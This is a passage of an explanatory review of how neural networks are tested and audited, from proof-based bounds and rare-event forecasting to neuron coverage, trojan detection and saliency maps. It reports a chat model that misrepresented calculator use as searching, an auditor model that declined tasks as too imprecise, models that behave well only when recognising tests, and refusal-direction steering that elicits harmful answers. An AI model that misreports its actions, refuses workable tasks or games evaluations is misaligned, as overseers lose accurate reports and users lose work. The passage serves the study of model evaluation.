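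The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. A trained network's weights never match a neat mechanism exactly, and the remainder looks like noise. Suppose 100 leftover terms can each shift a score by up to 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total shift is typically about 1. A proof can't rely on this cancellation, so it must allow for a shift of 10. In a deeper network, the allowance from each layer would carry into the next, and the bound could soon become too loose to be useful.

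Even in these one-layer models, the researchers could not shorten the copying part of the proof much, and the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. They left larger models to future work, along with the multilayer perceptrons and normalisation that ordinary transformers contain. They also suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what the noise typically does.

### Estimates without running the model

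The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has pursued that last idea for several years. Its *Research update* describes a heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm that estimates a precisely defined quantity, such as a model's failure rate, from a set of formal arguments about it. The algorithm may treat two things as independent until an argument shows otherwise. People don't have to understand the arguments. *Competing with sampling* allows the explanation of a network to be as large as the network and just as unreadable to a person, as long as an algorithm can use it.

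The group is currently working toward the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that for any type of network, given a suitable explanation of its structure, some "mechanistic" algorithm can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same computation. Because the explanation could simply contain the answer, the principle requires the algorithm to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network from one explanation. The group expects an algorithm that matches sampling in every case to do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

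The group has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example shows the idea. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all of 100 random inputs, and the only available argument supports an average output of 0. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count the 1s on those 100 inputs and keep the estimate of 0 for the rest, so with $2^n$ possible inputs it would answer $100/2^n$. This guards against a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because good behaviour on the tested inputs counts as evidence about other inputs only if something in the network explains it.

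The strongest result so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks of stacked layers, with random, untrained weights. Its algorithm estimates a network's average output without running the network on any inputs. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs, which is a bell curve in every dimension. It then calculates, layer by layer, how the weights change the distribution's means, variances, correlations, and higher-order terms that measure departures from a bell curve. The mean at the last layer is the estimate.

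On networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, the most detailed version was less efficient than sampling. The researchers also tested rare events by estimating how often an output of a four-layer network exceeded a high threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30%. Sampling would need more than six million runs for the same accuracy, about 1,100 times as much computation. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The advantage in elapsed time is less clear, because minor operations that the researchers have not optimised take up most of the running time.

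A network of this kind has only about 300,000 weights and is untrained, so it has no learned structure to explain. The method's guarantees do not cover trained networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account of the group's plans by one of its researchers, says that the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of using such structure, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

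The plan for trained networks is to record structure as it forms during training, because it might be hard to find in the finished weights. *Competing with sampling* allows the search for an explanation to take as long as training, which would double the cost of producing a model. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs. Nobody has one for the questions people ask a chatbot, though the group thinks it could fit one to samples of real inputs.

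### Forecasts from outputs alone

Black-box methods can also do better than counting failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe that a prompt that seems harmless in one trial may still produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 or 100,000 trials. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. If testers can measure these probabilities, even a test with no failures is informative, because the probabilities show how close each prompt came to causing a failure.

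The forecast concerns the most dangerous prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for large $n$ a transformed version of this quantity lies on a straight line:

$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big)\approx \alpha\log n+\beta$$

Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest values in their test set and extended it. For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of about $10^{-6}$, and the worst in 1,000 about $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with every further factor of ten, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

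The researchers tested this on Claude models with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of just the most dangerous ones.

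Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run per prompt. Measuring the probability of any useful harmful answer is more realistic but requires repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 responses per prompt, so a test with 1,000 prompts would need at least 100,000 responses. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and the researchers did not examine what happens when the distributions differ.

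*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI tests new models on real conversations to forecast how they will behave after release. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information and the old model's last response, and has the new model write a response instead. Automated graders then look for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and a separate audit looks for new kinds. After release, OpenAI applies the same graders to real traffic to check the forecasts. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

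The forecasts' median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the accompanying paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares the method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases where the rate of some disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 and the usual test in 7.

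Simulation had more trouble beating a much cruder forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4's rates would be the same as the previous model's. OpenAI had registered in advance the hypothesis that simulation would predict the rates better, but the results didn't support it. Simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more useful for larger changes, and was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

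The method also revealed a failure that OpenAI had not been tracking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. An automated audit of the simulated conversations found it, and it was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour that the company knew of in ChatGPT traffic from the period. OpenAI ran the audit after release, but it would have caught the problem if run beforehand. Calculator hacking also produced the largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4, with a predicted rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and a real rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the tools responded. They calculate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

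Simulation also weakens one of the main objections to testing, that models may recognise when they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations, compared with nearly 100% of traditional test cases. However, OpenAI says simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000.

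### Steering a chat model towards its failures

Access to internals could therefore help most with very rare failures. The best evidence from models that people use comes from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), which applied importance sampling to five open chat models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The paper first showed that a single trial per request missed many failures. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, choosing the likeliest token at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 varied answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

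To measure such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model. They steered its activations along a direction that earlier interpretability research had found to control refusal, which made the model less likely to refuse requests. They then sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. They kept the altered model close to the original, for example by steering only the first part of an answer, because otherwise a few answers with huge weights would dominate the estimate.

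This method matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needed only 500 samples to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas the same number of ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer. The evidence is weaker for lower probabilities, because the brute-force check used 10,000 samples per request, too few to confirm probabilities much smaller than one in 10,000.

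The method estimates the risk of one prompt at a time, and rewording a prompt can change its risk enormously. Phi-4's estimated risk was $5\times10^{-12}$ for a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but $1.5\times10^{-3}$ for the most harmful of 25 paraphrases. A developer therefore needs estimates for many prompts, which the extreme-value method also requires. Jones and colleagues had suggested combining importance sampling with that method to reduce the computation needed. Angell and colleagues tried a similar combination on 7,725 paraphrased requests and found that estimates from 30% of them reliably forecast the worst risks among the rest.

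Here a finding about a model's internals reduced the compute needed to forecast its behaviour. The saving is much smaller than the thousandfold saving on untrained networks, but the method works on chat models in use and requires only the weights and some examples for finding the direction. It has not been shown to work for models that reason at length before answering or for multi-turn conversations. It also covers only failures that somebody can already describe, because it needs a direction to steer in and a judge that recognises a harmful answer.

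It is also unclear how much of the saving depends on internals. Angell and colleagues compared their method with brute-force sampling, and they mention that a prompt could also produce the unsafe version of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no unsafe version. It samples only from the original model and periodically shifts computation towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. This method was also more efficient than ordinary sampling, on both small and large language models. A fair test of what steering adds would give all three methods the same prompts and the same computing budget.

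## Does access to a network's internals make tests better at finding faults?

Testers of ordinary software often look inside a program to see which parts their tests have missed. Under DO-178C, the standard for software on aircraft, developers of the most critical programs must show that their tests run every statement. They must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, a rule called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose an alarm sounds if a plane is low and its wheels are up. One test with both conditions true runs the line that sounds the alarm. The rule also requires a test in which only the height differs and another in which only the wheels differ. For a decision with ten conditions, as few as 11 tests can satisfy the rule, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

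Under the standard, developers must also derive their tests from written requirements. If none of those tests runs a line of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

### Neuron coverage

Counting lines of code doesn't work for neural networks, because almost any input runs all of them. When Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, gave ten random inputs to each of 15 networks, the inputs ran 100% of the code every time. Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network, and it outputs a single number. A set of tests $T$ covers a neuron if at least one test raises its output above a threshold $t$. Neuron coverage is the proportion of the network's neurons $N$ that the tests cover:

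$$\text{coverage}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \text{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Suppose a network has six neurons, and one image produces the outputs 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. With a threshold of 0, the image covers four of the six neurons, or 67%. With a threshold of 0.75, it covers one, or 17%. If a second image activates the fifth neuron, coverage at the lower threshold rises to 83%. In the experiment with ten random inputs, the threshold was 0.75 and coverage never exceeded 34%.

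DeepXplore generates tests using several networks that do the same job, starting from an input on which they agree. It uses gradients to change the input so that one network moves towards a different answer while the others keep theirs. At the same time, it tries to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. If the networks end up disagreeing, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the new input. Pei and colleagues found thousands of disagreements this way. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left, but on a slightly darker version of the same picture it steered right, into a guardrail.

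The program's success probably did not come from coverage. In three trials on handwritten digits, it found 734 to 871 disagreements when it ignored coverage, and 10% to 14% fewer when it also tried to raise coverage. Pei and colleagues considered the reduction worthwhile because the new images were more varied, and many disagreements can have the same cause. But they measured variety by how much the pixels had changed, which does not show that the causes were different. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults credited to high coverage were more likely found by searching for adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a network fail.

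Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this on a larger scale. They modified two standard attack methods to also raise neuron coverage, and generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks. They then compared each set's coverage with how often its images fooled the network. Only 2 of 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images. They warn against generating tests to maximise coverage, but don't conclude that it is useless.

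One explanation is that coverage depends on what the network has learned, which may differ from what it should have learned. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a test set with high coverage may share the biases of the training data. If a driving network has never seen a tram, it may have no neuron that responds to trams, and tests without trams could still reach full coverage. Aviation developers use written requirements to guard against such omissions, but nobody has written requirements for individual neurons.

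Researchers have since proposed many refinements. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, describe six measures, including a version of modified condition/decision coverage. Neural Coverage, a measure published in 2023, drops the threshold and records how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, show that adding tests can lower this score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set includes both original tests.

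To deal with this, Neural Coverage counts only tests that raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues also describe Input Domain Coverage, which counts combinations of features in the test inputs without using any information about the network's neurons. It correlates strongly with finding faults.

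### Choosing which inputs to check

Internals might also help testers decide which inputs to check first. A company may record millions of user inputs but be able to pay people to label only a few thousand. It would like to start with the ones its model gets wrong.

In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) compared 39 ways of ordering test inputs on three image tasks and one with film reviews. Some methods use neuron coverage, and others use "surprise", which measures how far an input's activations are from those the training data produced. The simplest use only the probabilities the network gives to each possible answer. One of these, DeepGini, calculates $1-\sum_c p_c^2$, where $p_c$ is the probability of answer $c$. With two possible answers, the score is 0.5 if both have equal probability and about 0.02 if one has a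 probability of 99%.

The table gives results for ordinary digits and film reviews. A score near 100% means nearly all the errors came first, and random ordering scores 50% on average.

| Method | Reads activations inside the network | Score on digits | Score on film reviews | Time on digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, eight versions | Yes | 39–57% | 27–60% | 11–53 seconds |
| Distance-based surprise | Yes | 92% | 66% | 1,060 seconds |
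| DeepGini | No | 98% | 74% | 1 second |
| One minus the highest probability | No | 98% | 74% | 1 second |

The surprise measure did much better than chance on both tasks, so the activations contained useful information. But using the output probabilities worked better and took about a thousandth of the time on digits. Internals were more useful for the related task of choosing inputs for retraining, where two surprise measures clearly beat DeepGini on film reviews with artificial typing and translation errors.

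Ordering inputs by uncertainty puts confident mistakes last, and a network with a hidden trigger may give its wrong answer with high confidence. Ordering also can't reveal a failure unless one of the inputs causes it, and a rare trigger may not appear in any of them.

### Working backwards from a wrong answer

Feature synthesis works without an example of the failure. The tester picks an output, such as "cicada", and uses gradients to build a picture that makes the network produce it. If the picture looks like a fork, then forks may cause the network to output "cicada".

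*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on planted trojans, which make a network give a particular wrong answer when the input contains a trigger. The researchers planted 12 in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four responded to a small patch, such as a smiley face, four to a visual style, such as the texture of jellybeans across the whole image, and four to everyday objects. One of the object trojans made the network label about 31% of photographs containing a fork as cicadas.

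The researchers first tried 16 feature attribution methods on images that already contained a trigger patch. Most struggled to highlight the patch better than a simple edge detector. The researchers then used nine feature-synthesis tools to make pictures for each trojan, and asked 100 people per tool to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. No tool was successful on the style trojans.

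Two of the tools made pictures for neurons deep inside the network that were strongly linked to the wrong answer. These pictures helped people less than ones made for the answer itself. The more successful tools needed access to the network to calculate gradients, but they didn't depend on understanding what its inner neurons did.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry in a follow-up contest beat the 49% record. Contestants also tried to identify four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), and two of the five entries named all four. Both compared the network with a clean one, which the developer of a new model may not have. Style trojans remained hard to find.

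Neither study compared the tools with a black-box search, which might have done well on the everyday objects. If 31% of fork photographs are classified as cicadas, ten of them have about a 97% chance of producing at least one cicada. A tester could try ten photographs of each of 10,000 objects with 100,000 queries. The tester would need a list of objects that included forks, but would not need to know in advance that "cicada" was the suspicious answer. The synthesis tools were given that answer to work back from. Without it, someone would have to examine the tools' pictures for all 1,000 classes.

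### Reading weights or running experiments

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that the language model GPT-6 Astra could read the weights of small networks and tell what the networks had learned to do. Critics objected that the report mixed this ability with the ability to analyse models by writing and running code. Liu and Yang tested the two separately in *Computation, not weight access* (2026).

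Liu and Yang trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights to predict death in simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage. In most experiments, the planted relationship was either a rise in risk once a laboratory value passed 6 or a rise only when two laboratory values were both high. Some networks had no planted relationship. GPT-6 Astra had to explain each network and write a simpler formula that gave similar predictions. Liu and Yang counted a relationship as recovered if it had the right direction in the formula and at least half its strength in the network.

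Without tools, the model recovered the relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. At 3,457 weights it became unreliable, and recovered the relationship between two laboratory values in only one of three attempts. With a calculator that let it run code on the network, the model recovered the relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks that had no such relationship. In 12 of the 39 runs, the calculator only returned predictions for patients the model invented, and the resulting formulas were as accurate as those from runs where the calculator contained the weights.

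Liu and Yang also tested whether the model could find a more realistic fault. They trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. The network's predicted odds of death for that group were about a fifth of what they should have been (1.6 too low in log-odds). With the calculator, GPT-6 Astra found the group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. It raised one false alarm in six runs on a network trained on complete records. A script that searched combinations of patient characteristics found the group in under a second, but put the age limit at 70.

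The results depended heavily on the system instruction. When it was "Answer the user's request", the model declined 17 of 21 tasks that asked it to find or repair a fault without tools, often arguing that the question was too imprecise to have an answer. With a paragraph telling it to choose a reasonable interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24, so a study that used only the first instruction would have badly underestimated the model.

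Repairing a network does require its weights, and GPT-6 Astra did worst at repairs. In one task, it had to raise the log-odds for the women farmers by 1.6 without changing them for other patients. With the calculator, it raised the women's log-odds by about 1.5 but also shifted other patients' by an average of 0.2. A script did slightly better.

### Faults in models of real patients

Liu and Yang's second study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), used data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. They trained eight models, ranging from logistic regression to neural networks, to predict death or disability from 25 facts about each patient. They then made three flawed copies of each model. One copy underestimated the risk for a group of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third predicted a sudden jump in risk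 at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times using only queries, without knowing which ones had flaws.

The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three misses were all on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the sample is effectively 24 models, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the task found all 24 flaws, but they wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of known risk factors. The language model had to devise its own search and supply the medical knowledge itself.

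The auditor also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of these reports against the models, using rules fixed in advance, and 655 (60%) failed. Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail. Later analysis showed that 412 of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to pass. Nearly all of these described small steps in models built from decision trees, whose predictions naturally move in steps. The median step was 0.15 in log-odds, enough to raise a 20% risk to about 22.5%. Another 79 reports were true only for some patients. The remaining 164 (15% of the reports that could be checked) described something that the analysis could not find in the model.

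A developer needs the serious flaw to stand out, and in 68 of the 69 successful runs it was the first problem listed. But the auditor also listed problems in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, and in 6 of those the first one passed the check. A developer who ran the check on only the first problem in each report would therefore flag at least 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models and 6 of the 24 on clean ones. At those rates, if 5 models in 100 were flawed, the developer would get about 5 correct alarms and 24 alarms on clean models. Those 24 would point to real features of the models, some of which a doctor might want changed, but they would still take time to review.

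The models also contained noise. GPT-6 Astra found 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, such as two symptoms that together raised the risk more than expected. Only 11% of these held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs, so an accurate description of a model can still describe patients poorly.

Liu and Yang provided the weights only for the two clean neural networks, and the weights made little difference there to how well the auditor's formula matched the model. The main comparison between queries and weights is therefore still the one on simulated patients. Both studies used small models, and the flaws in the second study were large. Its prompt also named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the result doesn't show what the auditor would find without that help.

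Auditors could also query the models very easily. The median audit of a stroke model used the calculator only 12 times, but each use could run code for up to a minute on any number of invented patients. Liu and Yang contrast their first study with one by Nusrat and Nusrat on small networks for planning radiotherapy, in which an auditor with few queries and no calculator did worse than one that read the weights.

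### When queries can replace internals

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that outside auditors need more than the ability to query a model. AI systems accept so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and no finite number of queries can guarantee good behaviour without further assumptions. With access to the internals, auditors can mount stronger attacks, diagnose faults more closely, and retrain a model slightly to see whether harmful abilities come back.

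This is compatible with Liu and Yang's results, because a stroke model has few inputs and each has a name. Twenty-one of the 25 inputs are yes-or-no facts. There are only 1,561 ways to choose one, two or three of them, so a script can check every group of patients defined this way. With 1,000 invented patients per group, this takes about 1.6 million predictions, which require little computation for such a small model. The auditor could also test rare conditions by inventing as many patients with them as it needed. One planted flaw affected only unconscious patients, who made up 1% of the data, and the auditor found it in all three runs.

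A chatbot has no comparable list of conditions to try. Suppose one token in its 100,000-token vocabulary triggers a hidden behaviour. Trying every token takes 100,000 queries, or $1,000 at one cent each. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens, there are $10^{15}$ possibilities. Trying them all would cost $10 trillion and take about 32 years at a million queries per second.

The search is much easier if part of the trigger has a visible effect. If the first correct token makes the hidden behaviour slightly more likely, the tester can find that token, keep it, and move on to the next. Trying 100,000 tokens in each of three rounds takes 300,000 queries. The tester needs to see the output probabilities or sample enough answers to detect a small change.

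Gradients are most useful here because they show the effect of every small change to the input at once. A tester without them can change each input number in turn, which takes one query per number plus one for comparison. That is 26 queries for a stroke model with 25 inputs, but about 150,000 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Someone with the weights can calculate the same gradient with about as much computation as three runs of the model. For the photograph, a search of 100 steps would therefore take the equivalent of about 300 runs with the weights and 15 million without them. Other black-box methods can estimate gradients with fewer queries, but less precisely. Casper and colleagues note that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones, and that some of the best attacks on private models came from running a white-box attack on an open model and reusing the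 result.

If only the complete trigger has any effect, gradients with respect to the input may not help either. Wu and Hilton's example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash poses the same difficulty. An auditor who has the weights can still try a latent attack, which changes the activations directly until the harmful behaviour appears. This could show that a model is capable of the behaviour even if nobody finds the trigger. It could also raise a false alarm, because there may be no real input that would produce the altered activations.

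Casper and colleagues also think internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no probe can predict from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This evidence would apply to far more conversations than an auditor could test. But the information might be present in a form that the probes couldn't detect, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much effort went into building them.

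Queries can replace access to a network's internals if the auditor can run many of them, if the auditor can list the conditions that might matter or the fault is common enough to turn up by chance, and if a program can recognise a wrong answer. Small clinical models can meet all of these requirements. With a large language model, the auditor often can't list the conditions or rely on chance to find the fault, and a person or another model may have to judge the answers. Access to internals then has a clear advantage if it provides a gradient to follow, as it did for the image trojans. For triggers that give no signal when partly matched, access allows other methods, but the argument for access doesn't establish how often they work.

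Liu and Yang note that a hospital could have a model audited through queries without the vendor disclosing the model's weights. For larger models, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run white-box analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They also recommend giving auditors information about how the developer built the model, including its training data. In the case of the women farmers, someone who knew how the hospital recorded deaths might have suspected the fault before running any queries.

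## Have explanations exposed faults in image and clinical models?

The best-known case of finding a fault by reading a model also involved hospital records. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

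Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had lowered their death rate.

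Developers normally check a model on held-out data, which are records kept out of training. That check could not have revealed this fault, because the held-out patients with asthma received the same intensive care. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of these patients die under intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% would score much better on the held-out records than one that predicts 25%. Adding more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the fault either.

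The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to remove it. They still rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need fixing. For instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment.

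Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new readable model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. The model adds up one contribution from each fact and ten from pairs of facts, so a doctor can check the whole model by looking at 56 graphs. The asthma graph showed that asthma still lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it too, which the original project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause but left it to further investigation. Readability did not reduce accuracy here, since the model's AUC of 0.857 was slightly higher than those of the less readable methods they tried.

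Finding the asthma pattern may not have required a readable model. A tester could have taken a few hundred patients, changed "asthma" from no to yes, and watched the neural network's predictions fall. The AI auditor in Liu and Yang's stroke study found planted flaws with similar queries. But asthma's effect in a network can vary from patient to patient, so the tester would learn only about the patients tested. In the readable model, the graphs for asthma and for any pairs of variables that include it show its whole effect. With either method, someone has to know that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia to recognize the pattern as a fault.

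In a talk two years later, Caruana (2017) argued that even a model with an AUC of 0.95 on test data is unsafe for patients unless a human expert can understand and edit it. The asthma case is good evidence that test accuracy is not enough, but weaker evidence that reading the model is the only solution.

### Shortcuts in images

Image models can also give right answers for bad reasons. Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse was reading its questioners' faces and could not answer without seeing them.

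Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers that both did well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They used a feature attribution method that divides a classifier's output score among the pixels, and drew the shares as a heat map. For pictures of horses, the heat maps of one classifier, a neural network, centred on the horse and rider. The heat maps of the other, which used a different technique called Fisher vectors, centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. When the researchers cut out the tag, the second classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

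This was a real discovery, because nobody had noticed the tags, and test accuracy didn't reveal the problem since the held-out pictures had them too. But people who inspected heat maps for all 20 kinds of object in the same study missed another shortcut. The researchers had padded the borders of photographs to make them square. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the neural network had learned to use it. The researchers found this only after a program grouped similar heat maps and one group of aeroplanes stood out. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

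Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played a pinball video game. Its heat maps did not highlight the flippers, because the network scored by nudging the table so that the ball repeatedly passed over the same switch. Anyone watching the game could have seen this strategy without a heat map.

Shortcuts of this kind matter more in medicine. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease accurately from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way. The 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while those without it came from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two sources, even a medically irrelevant one, could therefore help a network give the right answer.

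A black-box test gave the first sign of a fault. When DeGrave and colleagues tested the networks on X-rays from hospitals in Spain, predictive performance fell by half. Using simpler models or a stricter definition of a positive case did not help. The researchers then looked for the cause with saliency maps, which are heat maps of the most influential pixels. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

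To check this, the researchers swapped the letters between one positive and one negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive X-ray and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Out of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect.

Testing at other hospitals revealed that something was wrong, the saliency maps suggested what it was, and the edited X-rays confirmed it. There were also ways to suspect the same problem without saliency maps. DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the images from each source, which requires no model, and the different markers were visible in the averages. Anyone who knew that the positive and negative X-rays came from different places also had reason to expect a shortcut.

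DeGrave and colleagues go further and argue that explanations should be required before clinical use, because some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. They found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both, a network could gain accuracy everywhere by recognising men, and no drop in performance would reveal it. This is a good reason not to rely on outside testing alone. However, a saliency map would only highlight parts of the chest, and someone would still have to guess that they indicated sex. Testing men and women separately would be more direct, since recognising sex gives no advantage when all the patients are the same sex.

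### What heat maps miss

Published successes don't show how often explanations fail. Julius Adebayo and various co-authors investigated this in three studies of models with planted flaws.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on the model. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training images. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both cases.

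Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Two simpler methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests. Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients maps, for example, still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the maps' values no longer matched the original ones. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures much like those of the methods that failed. A person who expects the network to look at the bird will find such a picture convincing even if the network relies on something else.

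The second study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), tested heat maps on several kinds of fault. In one test, the researchers trained a network on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest. The network then classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, showing that it had learned to rely on the background. The heat maps correctly emphasised the background. In another test, the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. The heat maps were little help here, because an image's map looked much the same whether the network had learned the right label for it or the wrong one.

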